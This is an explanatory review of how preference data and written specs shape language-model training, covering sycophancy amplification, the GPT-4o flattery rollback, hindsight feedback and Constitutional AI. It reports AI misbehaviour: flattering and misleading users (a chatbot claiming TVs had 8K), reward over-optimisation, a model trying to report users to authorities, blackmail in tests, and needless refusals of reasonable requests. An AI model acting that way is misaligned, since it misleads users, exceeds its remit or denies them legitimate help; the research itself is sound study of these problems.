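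Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of using the same principles across three datasets and six language models. One gave the whole list to an AI judge, and the other counted one vote per principle. The two methods picked the same reply only 73% of the time. The AI judge matched people's choices slightly more often than the vote did (64.5% against 60.7%).

Clifford and colleagues think an AI judge may be more accurate because it can use its own background preferences to fill in missing criteria and resolve conflicts, but this means the written principles explain less of its decisions. When they improved the principles by dropping weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones, the vote nearly matched the judge, with 64.6% accuracy against 65.5%. The two methods then agreed 78% of the time.

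This may also help explain why, in OpenAI's data, the model that applied the Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time, while the participants' own criteria matched the crowd's order in only about 60% of pairs for largely the same replies. A capable model already trained on human preferences interpreted the Spec, while the criteria were only combined into a points total. The two figures also may not measure agreement in quite the same way. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff understand what participants want better than the participants do.

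Language models also read individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model that applied the same principle twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement is random and the rest comes from different readings of the text. (The same ambiguity causes trouble when AI judges apply a developer's spec in training.)

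Very different lists of principles can fit the same choices. Clifford and colleagues had two models infer principles from the PRISM data. One model's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and focusing on relationships. The other's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about managing cash flow. Given the first list, an AI judge matched 65.7% of new choices, and given the second, it matched 66.0%. We can't tell from the choices which list is closer to what people value, or whether either list is close.

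### Would the rater accept the rule?

A rule can predict a rater's choices without being one the rater endorses. The length principle is the clearest example, since its wording describes a fault. The man at the food charity, on the other hand, endorsed rules that matched his choices less well than the learned model did. Accuracy measures how well a rule matches a rater's choices, including any mistaken ones.

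But people can endorse what someone else has inferred from their choices. At the food charity, 10 of the 15 people did so after seeing how much weight the model gave each factor and reviewing the cases it got wrong. The people whose rankings OpenAI used to revise its Spec had no such opportunity. Nor do people whose choices are used to infer a constitution, unless someone goes back and asks them.

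Developers are also starting to learn rubrics from choices, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does for long research reports. Its 16 annotators picked the better of two reports and explained why in one to three sentences, but wrote no rubrics. Before starting, they had to match at least 80% of a set of reference answers, which was meant to ensure that they interpreted four dimensions in their guidelines the same way. A rubric learned from their choices may therefore partly reproduce the guidelines. Even if it predicted those choices accurately, that wouldn't show whether the annotators agreed with the guidelines.

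A researcher could test whether a rater endorses an inferred rule by showing them the rule with choices it explains, choices it gets wrong, and new cases it would decide. The rater could then accept, reject or rewrite the rule. If they rejected a rule favoring longer replies, the developer would know not to train for length. But the developer wouldn't know which longer replies the rater had picked for their length rather than their quality, so the rater would still have to review some of those pairs.

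## What happens to raters' choices when a model is trained on them?

A rater may pick the gentle café reply only slightly more often than the blunt one, but a model trained on those picks can give gentle replies nearly every time. Whether this matters depends on what the raters were responding to. Researchers have studied the problem mostly through sycophancy, because many people say they want a truthful AI but give higher ratings to one that agrees with them.

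### From 55% to nearly always

Suppose raters compare pairs of replies that are equally accurate, clear and complete, but one reply in each pair flatters the user. The raters pick the flattering reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flattering replies score 0.2 higher. A model that only maximises its score will flatter every user, because the flattering reply always scores higher.

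Developers usually limit this with the penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by τ. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the exact solution for training with this penalty, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score ÷ τ), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In this example, the odds of a flattering reply grow by a factor of 1.2 if τ is 1, 7.4 if τ is 0.1, and 55 if τ is 0.05.

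| Weight of the penalty (τ) | Model that starts by flattering 50% of the time | Model that starts by flattering 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

A rater who picks the flattering reply in 11 pairs out of 20 could well object to a model that flatters 98 users in every 100, but nobody asks raters about the trained model's behavior. The second column also shows that a model that seldom flatters before training changes less at first. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model already gives one answer with high probability whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify.

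Developers can also leave the model as it is, have it write several replies, and send the one with the highest score. If half of its replies flatter, a batch of four will contain at least one flattering reply 94% of the time, and a flattering reply will be sent. A 51% preference among raters would be enough to cause this, because the reward model only has to score flattering replies higher.

Real replies differ in many ways, so flattery increases only if flattering replies are over-represented among those with high scores. To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.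 Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the model agree with users' mistakes more often on those questions and less often on the others.

These reward models scored truthful answers higher on most questions, and stronger optimisation helped on those, but training made the model's answers to the other questions worse.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour replies that agree with the user. Raters may prefer a reply that seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and mistake a correction for an error. If the second reason matters much, people who rate replies to their own messages should reward agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

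### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate the replies they receive by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that after the company added these ratings to GPT-4o's training as a new reward signal, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

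OpenAI believes that the new thumbs-up signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effects. Users who give a thumbs-up see only one reply, so their ratings aren't pairwise choices.

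Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, and the results looked good on clicks, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

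The rollback shows that OpenAI rejected the behaviour that users' feedback had encouraged, but not that those users rejected it too. OpenAI decided to roll the model back after two days of watching usage and internal signals, including feedback. It doesn't report asking the people who had liked the model whether they stood by their ratings.

### What people say about an AI that agrees with them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with an AI that supported or criticised them.

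Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the AI again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right (by 25% in the live conversations and by more in the imagined disputes) and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive ones.

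These results suggest, but don't prove, that people gave higher ratings to advice that left them worse off. The live conversations were about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The alternative was also harsh. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, say they told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants who preferred support to condemnation might have liked a balanced reply better than either.

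Participants also described the supportive AI as objective, fair or honest about as often as they described the critical one that way. Many of them apparently didn't realise they were rating flattery. By Sobel's argument about misinformed desires, their ratings expressed approval of an impartial adviser they mistakenly thought they had.

At the end of the study, Cheng and colleagues told participants that they had assigned the AI's stance in advance. This was an ideal time to ask for a second rating, but they report only ratings collected before this. They suggest that people's preferences may shift once the sycophancy is visible, but this is still a guess.

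In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels and in random order, then chose which they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

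This makes the preference harder to dismiss as a mistake, because someone who wants to feel understood and picks the AI that makes them feel understood may be getting what they want. A separate group of 228 people said that emotional support and validation mattered much more to them from friends and family than from an AI, but this doesn't mean they would refuse them from an AI.

The preference also lasted over time. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three AIs every other day for three weeks or used none. Those with the sycophantic AI kept rating their conversations as more helpful and felt increasingly understood. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people. Users might reconsider their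 ratings after learning about this side effect, but they would be unlikely to notice it on their own because it only appears when researchers compare groups.

Making a model more sycophantic doesn't always win it more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. About 400 people each used one of the four to discuss policy questions or emails they had written. In a separate test, where simulated users kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Participants still found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the default, which already agreed with users' stated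 views 72% of the time on one test.

People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra praise. If so, raters who compared a mildly flattering reply with an extremely flattering one might stop favoring more flattery beyond some level. A reward model trained only on mild examples has no data showing where that level is. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new choices between the trained model's own replies.

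Some users volunteer a considered view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, describes about 50 cases in which people sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and one wrote "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that the AI had confirmed, and most still believed them. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore hear about the regretted messages but would seldom learn about these false beliefs.

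### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Of these studies, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest to asking raters for a better-informed judgment in *RLHS*, which studies feedback given in hindsight. They argue that a rater who has just read some advice has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. A model can then raise its ratings by making people too optimistic. If raters see the outcome first, false optimism no longer raises the ratings.

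In the main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Only the chatbot can see the specifications. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback says that two of the televisions have 8K, while the one trained on hindsight feedback says that none do.

Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots on choices between two conversations, with one set of choices made before the outcome (immediate feedback) and the other after it. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes and made all 11,000 choices for each task. As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell.

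Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people in a mock shop. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices made in hindsight |
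|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings gave no sign that one chatbot was much worse, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. Both chatbots learned from pairwise choices, so the improvement came from what the simulated raters knew when they chose, not from replacing choices with rules.

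Hindsight is easy to apply in the mock shop, since the television either has 8K or doesn't. Participants also judged by an assigned requirement and had none of their own money at stake. An owner whose café fails after a gentle reply from the model would learn that the plan was bad, but could still disagree with the rater about how blunt the model should have been. The people in this study only evaluated the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't show how well real people's hindsight would work as training data.

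### Length, lists and exploiting the score

Training could amplify raters' liking for long replies in the same way as their liking for flattery. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of picking the overly lengthy reply matched 57% of the choices it applied to. If the reward model rewarded length itself, a model that wrote long replies half the time before training would write them 94% of the time afterwards, at τ = 0.1. The principle of picking numbered lists matched 73% of choices, so the same model would use them over 99.99% of the time if it had started at half. These are worst cases, since a good reward model may learn to favour completeness instead.

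*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) tested how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. Rewarding models only for length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. However, the study measured improvement using another language model's preferences, which may also have been biased toward long answers.

A model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised replies against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores for the replies kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

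More choices would help with over-optimisation, because the reward model would better predict what raters pick. They wouldn't help if raters pick replies they would reject on reflection. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement with the user is correlated with perceived quality and survives when a rater's full view is reduced to a single choice. This is right about more data of the same kind. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, checking raters against each other doesn't remove a bias they share either.

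But the argument fails if the developer changes what raters see. In the mock shop, the hindsight chatbot was trained on the same number of choices as the other chatbot. Developers can also show raters pairs of responses that are similar in length, so that raters can't choose by length, or use independent raters instead of the people who wrote the messages.

Shapira and colleagues instead propose lowering the scores of replies that agree with a user's false belief, by just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. In a case like the 55% example, the deduction would be 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' leaning. They haven't tried this in training, and it needs software that can distinguish tactful neutrality from quiet agreement. Someone also has to decide that agreeing with false beliefs is a fault, since that can't be inferred from the raters' choices alone.

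### When raters picture different users

Raters may also disagree because they imagine different people asking the question. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks why the sky is blue. A rater who pictures a student may want the physics, while one who pictures a five-year-old may want a story about a flashlight. Each could stand by their choice for the user they had in mind, but the developer's record doesn't show who that was. Raters agree only about 65% of the time on comparisons like these, probably in part because of unstated differences like this.

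According to Pitis and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a standard reward model combines raters' choices by the Borda rule. This voting method gives a reply a point each time a rater ranks it above another reply.

Suppose 55 raters picture a student and rank a scientific explanation first, a plain one second and a story third. Another 45 picture a child and rank the plain explanation first, the story second and the scientific one third. If an option earns one point each time a rater ranks another option below it, the plain explanation gets 145 points, the scientific one 110 and the story 45. After heavy optimisation, the model gives everyone the plain explanation, although 55% of raters prefer the scientific one. This might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranked the plain explanation last, but no rater chose it as a policy.

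The Borda rule also doesn't account for how much is at stake. For example, a user might ask whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back. One reply gives a dose, and the other starts with a question about kidney disease, which can make the drug dangerous. Ninety raters who picture a healthy user and find the question mildly annoying would outvote ten who picture a patient with failing kidneys.

Asking raters how much the difference matters would let the ten count for more. It would also introduce the problems of rating scales, since one rater's 90 may be another's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The developer could then see that a reply is fine for most users and terrible for a few, but not who those few are.

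Pitis and colleagues propose that developers state the context. They used GPT-4 Turbo to create over 20,000 examples in which the better of two replies depends entirely on a stated criterion. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one criterion favouring nutritional facts and another the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, a small reward model picked the reply marked as correct 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the criterion, it did so 87% of the time, and further training on such examples raised this to 98.5%.

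The gain is this large because Pitis and colleagues built the examples so that only the context could decide the answer. On RewardBench, an existing test, giving the same small model context raised its accuracy only from 82% to 83%. The correct answers in the new examples came from a language model, so these results show that reward models can use a stated context, not that raters would endorse the outcome. Still, a choice labelled "for a five-year-old" is much easier for a rater to review later than one with no label.

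### The case for training on choices

People recognise some qualities, such as tone, that they can't easily describe. The GPT-4o episode supports this, although it is the standard example of feedback going wrong. OpenAI's Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch. The warning came from people who used the model and disliked its behaviour before they could say why. They had spent more time with it than a user who rates a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they knew the Spec well, so their reactions were closer to considered judgments.

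Training also amplifies good tendencies. If raters pick the clearer of two explanations only 55% of the time, because the difference is subtle and they are tired, then by the same arithmetic the trained model gives the clearer one 88% or 98% of the time. Most of those raters would presumably endorse that result on reflection.

Strong preferences can also outweigh weak ones. Suppose a model can give one flattering reply or ten honest ones. Raters prefer the flattering reply to each of nine honest ones 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is unusually kind and clear, to the flattering reply 95% of the time. The tenth reply scores about 2.9 above the flattering one, so a heavily optimised model will give it almost every time. In the café case, this would be a reply that mentions the twelve seats without contempt. Raters could pick it out immediately, even if none of them could have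 written it or a rule describing it, but only if the model produces it and the developer shows it to them.

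## What happens to written rules when a model is trained on them?

A written rule covers replies that nobody has seen, while raters can only choose among the replies a developer shows them. But a rule usually reaches the model through an AI judge and a reward model, and its meaning can change at each step. Researchers have mostly measured how safe or helpful the trained model is, or how closely it follows the text of the rules. In the best-known experiments, they didn't later ask raters whether they still endorsed the rules.

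### The café rule on its way into a model

The café rater wrote that when someone asks for frank comments, the AI should name the most serious problem first and not soften it. Suppose a developer trains a model on this rule with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. The rule might change like this:

| Step | What the rule becomes | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Choose the response that is most frank about the most serious problem" | The condition disappears, and enough frankness becomes as much as possible |
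| Judging | Thousands of verdicts, mostly for the blunter reply | The judge has its own reading of "frank" |
| Reward model | Higher scores for replies that open with criticism | The score follows whatever the winning replies have in common |
| Training | Criticism first in nearly every reply | A mild tendency becomes a fixed habit |

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) reworded the public's statements in much this way, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new wording always favours the more respectful reply, even when both are respectful. A rule about frankness reworded this way could favour the contemptuous café reply over one that states the seating problem clearly and politely.

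*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that Constitutional AI has no step that explicitly checks whether a rule applies to the conversation. A judge given the frankness rule and two replies about a child's poem might therefore pick the harsher reply, even though nobody asked for frank comments.

The text of a rule also doesn't determine how strongly each verdict counts in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had the judge reason step by step. It then assigned probabilities close to 100% to most of its verdicts, and models trained on those verdicts gave more extreme replies. Capping the probabilities at 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6. The same rule can therefore change a model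 a little or a lot, depending on a setting that the rule's author never sees.

### Sixteen principles instead of human labels

Bai and colleagues tested whether a short list of principles could replace people's judgments about harm. They wrote 16 principles in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way. An AI judge made 182,831 comparisons about harm, each using one principle drawn at random, so it applied each principle about 11,400 times. People still made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. The baseline models learned from people's choices about both harm and helpfulness.

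Crowdworkers then talked to the models and picked the better replies. They found the models trained on principles less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But the test measured which replies workers preferred under Anthropic's instructions, and those instructions had changed. Evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" had done well in Anthropic's earlier data. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained the objection. The models trained on human choices had learned from the old data, so they did worse partly because Anthropic had changed its mind about evasiveness.

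This makes the comparison less fair, but it also shows an advantage of rules. Anthropic could write its new view into the principles, whereas updating the human data would have required collecting thousands of choices again.

With too much training, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. They could also be overly harsh. After seeing these results, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage accusatory replies, and thought this helped. The crowdworkers had no say in the revision.

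### Principles from the public

In Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they thought this kind of training couldn't carry out, which left 275. One that they removed was that the AI should report illegal activity. (He and colleagues note that a later model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes did try to report users to the authorities.)

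Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = (share agreeing in the first group) × (share agreeing in the second group)

A statement's score was its share of support in one group multiplied by its share in the other, and it needed about 0.723 to be included. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group some protection, since a statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores only 0.38. But Huang and colleagues, not the participants, chose the cut-off, and they set it so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

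Researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics differed by less than half a point. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Hired raters' judgments showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harm scores differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels these scores "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

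The models also differed in how they answered. The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model seemed to decline survey questions about politics more often. It was also less polite on some controversial topics, perhaps because its constitution includes less about avoiding condescension.

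Participants who voted for objectivity may have wanted all of this, or only the answer about the moon. Huang and colleagues don't report showing participants the replies. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Many small rules

General principles leave a judge a lot of room. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a study from OpenAI, broke a detailed safety policy into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". An AI judge estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply. The developer multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary reward:

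total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

For the café plan, a developer might give a weight of 2 to "names the most serious problem first" and −3 to "shows contempt for the user". If the judge gives these probabilities of 95% and 80% for the blunt reply, the rules contribute 1.9 − 2.4 = −0.5. For the gentle reply, with probabilities of 10% and 5%, they contribute 0.05. A third reply that names the problem first and politely might get 90% and 5%, for a total of 1.65. This third reply scores highest on the rules only because someone included contempt and gave it a large enough weight.

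Mu and colleagues compared three models, all trained on human choices about helpfulness. One was then trained further on human safety ratings, and another on rule-based rewards. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the replies without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
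| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on rules had the higher combined score because it refused fewer reasonable requests, although the model trained on human ratings was safer. The combined score treats the two percentages as equally important. If a one-point rise in unsafe replies is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a one-point rise in needless refusals, the model trained on human ratings is better.

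The human annotators also followed written rules. They had detailed guidelines for the same policy and had worked with similar ones for months. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a model to follow a company's policy, and doesn't show how rules compare with raters' own preferences. In another of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would be useless to people in other countries. A developer can correct that by adding a sentence to the rules, but would have to pay people to redo the ratings.

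Splitting the policy into statements works only if the judge can apply them. On 518 replies hand-labelled by the researchers, the smallest judge assessed 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest 94%. Rubrics apply the same approach to individual prompts, but a language model often writes them, which adds another step where the author's intent can be misread.

### Models that read the rules themselves

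Under rule-based rewards, the model in training never sees the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that instead teaches a reasoning model the text of OpenAI's safety specifications and trains it to reason about the relevant passages before it answers. An AI judge still scores the answers against the specification, as BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains, so training still depends on how the judge interprets it. The goal is safety as OpenAI's policy defines it, and raters' approval plays no part in this step. Jin, Wu and colleagues point out in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that researchers know much less about how well this works in open models, which typically reason less well.

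A developer can also have the model check its replies during use. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of principles and had it answer, rate its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and rewrite the answer if any rating was too low. This reduced rare but serious violations, because models were better at spotting a violation than at avoiding one. The team deliberately measured conformity to the principles instead of people's preferences, so a model could do very well on this test with principles that nobody endorses.

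Putting values in a model's instructions doesn't always make it follow them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, then put each model's ranking in its instructions and gave it moral dilemmas. Including the ranking didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to it, and for many models it made the match worse. The paper cites earlier work in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A ranking of 16 values may be hard to apply for both models and people.

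Training on text about the rules may work better than instructions, but it also has limits. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* reports that extra training on a large collection of documents based on Anthropic's constitution made models with 120 billion parameters less likely to resort to blackmail in tests. The advantage didn't last in situations involving pressure or conflict, where a rater's rules and choices are also most likely to differ.

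In early 2025, *C3AI* observed that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained with Constitutional AI follows any particular principle. Others have since started to measure this. *SpecEval* found average adherence of 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution and 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's Spec. Its main scores use a judge from the same company as the model being tested, so if both misread a rule in the same way, the score won't reveal it. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an AI agent to provoke violations in long conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Newer models clearly follow their companies' texts much better, but these results don't measure whether people want what the texts require.

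### When the text runs out

A model can't follow a spec that contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions by having AI models write more than 300,000 prompts that each set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The team gave the prompts to 12 models from four companies and scored each reply from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The replies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 prompts.

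Models from different companies may diverge because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models that share one spec. Three AI judges decided whether each reply complied with it. They found that all five replies violated the spec on 0.7% of the prompts where the models answered alike and 9.7% of the prompts where the models differed most.

Some of these cases seem to be real contradictions. Under the Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous help. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, the judges could fault a model whether it complied or refused. But five failures don't prove that the Spec is contradictory, because a sixth reply might have satisfied it. The models may also have learned the Spec badly. And Zhang and colleagues designed the prompts to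 be difficult, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often specs fail in ordinary use.

Other cases showed gaps in the rules. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the replies, although most users would care a great deal about the difference. A rater making a pairwise choice would probably notice it immediately.

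The judges also disagreed about what the Spec meant. Two judges reached the same verdict about 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% if they had flagged replies at random at the same overall rate. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. One judge approved, citing a passage that allows a model to push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Another called the refusal a violation because the Spec lets users transform text they supply, and people could disagree about the case in the same way.

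He and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity one rule at a time. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Judges that each depart from the usual reading only occasionally can produce this much disagreement. If each independently has a 13% chance of doing so, all five will agree only about half the time. Still, a developer who relies on one judge gets that judge's reading without knowing that other readings exist.

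He and colleagues then had a language model rewrite five disputed rules until a judge reached the same verdict under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law. Small edits removed nearly all the disagreement. For example, a rule that replies "must discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty became a rule that they "must not promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. A soup recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but obeys the new one.

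That may or may not be what the original author meant. He et al. acknowledge that verdicts can be consistent without matching the rulemaker's intent. A developer could get consistent verdicts on the café rule by requiring the first sentence to state the most serious problem. Every judge could check that, but the rater might be surprised that it forbids opening with "Thanks for sharing this".

### Reasons or rules?

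Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly replaces the standalone rules of its 2023 list with reasons. Strict rules can miss unforeseen situations, and Anthropic also worries that a model may learn the wrong lesson from being trained on them. The constitution's example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might come to put protecting itself above the user's needs, and carry that attitude into other conversations.

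OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules, though its Model Spec also gives reasons. As the company described it in March 2026, the Spec has a few hard rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users can change. For example, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite the default against abuse. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model can't work out the right behaviour from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. With only that rule, the model would make those decisions and people would have nothing specific to debate. The company accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters.

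Adding a reason to the café rater's rule would probably help. Suppose the rule continued "because they may be about to spend money they can't get back". A judge could then see that the reply has to make the seating problem clear, and that contempt adds nothing. The five judges that He and colleagues tested generally read rules broadly, going by a rule's purpose instead of sticking to its words, so a judge that isn't given the purpose may just guess one.

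Reasons also give the judge more discretion, which it may use badly. It could decide that this owner sounds fragile and that the bad news can wait. If the rater had thought about fragile users and still wanted frankness, a strict rule would preserve that decision better. So reasons are probably better for situations the author didn't foresee, and strict rules for those the author has thought through.

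There is little experimental evidence on whether giving the reasons for rules helps a model apply them as intended. *C3AI* summarises a study by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless models, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. But a general principle is not a reason for a rule, and the study measured how the models behaved, not what the people who wrote the principles intended. A more direct test would be to have an AI assess replies using one person's rules, with and without the reasons for them, and then show that person the replies on which the verdicts differ.

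### Approving a text and approving what it produces

The best argument for specs is that people can read them. Someone who dislikes a rule can point to the sentence, argue against it and propose another. Nobody can do that with tens of thousands of pairwise choices because, as Bai and colleagues note, nobody can take in their combined effect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the same case for the public. A published spec also helps people tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or was intended. When GPT-4o started flattering its users, people could point out that OpenAI's Spec discouraged it.

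Regulators can use a text in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) reports that companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI agree to supply a specification that states the model's principles, how it should rank them, and which topics it should refuse. But readers can't tell from a specification how much a company relies on it in training. The institute noted that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 emphasised human and AI feedback and didn't mention Constitutional AI.

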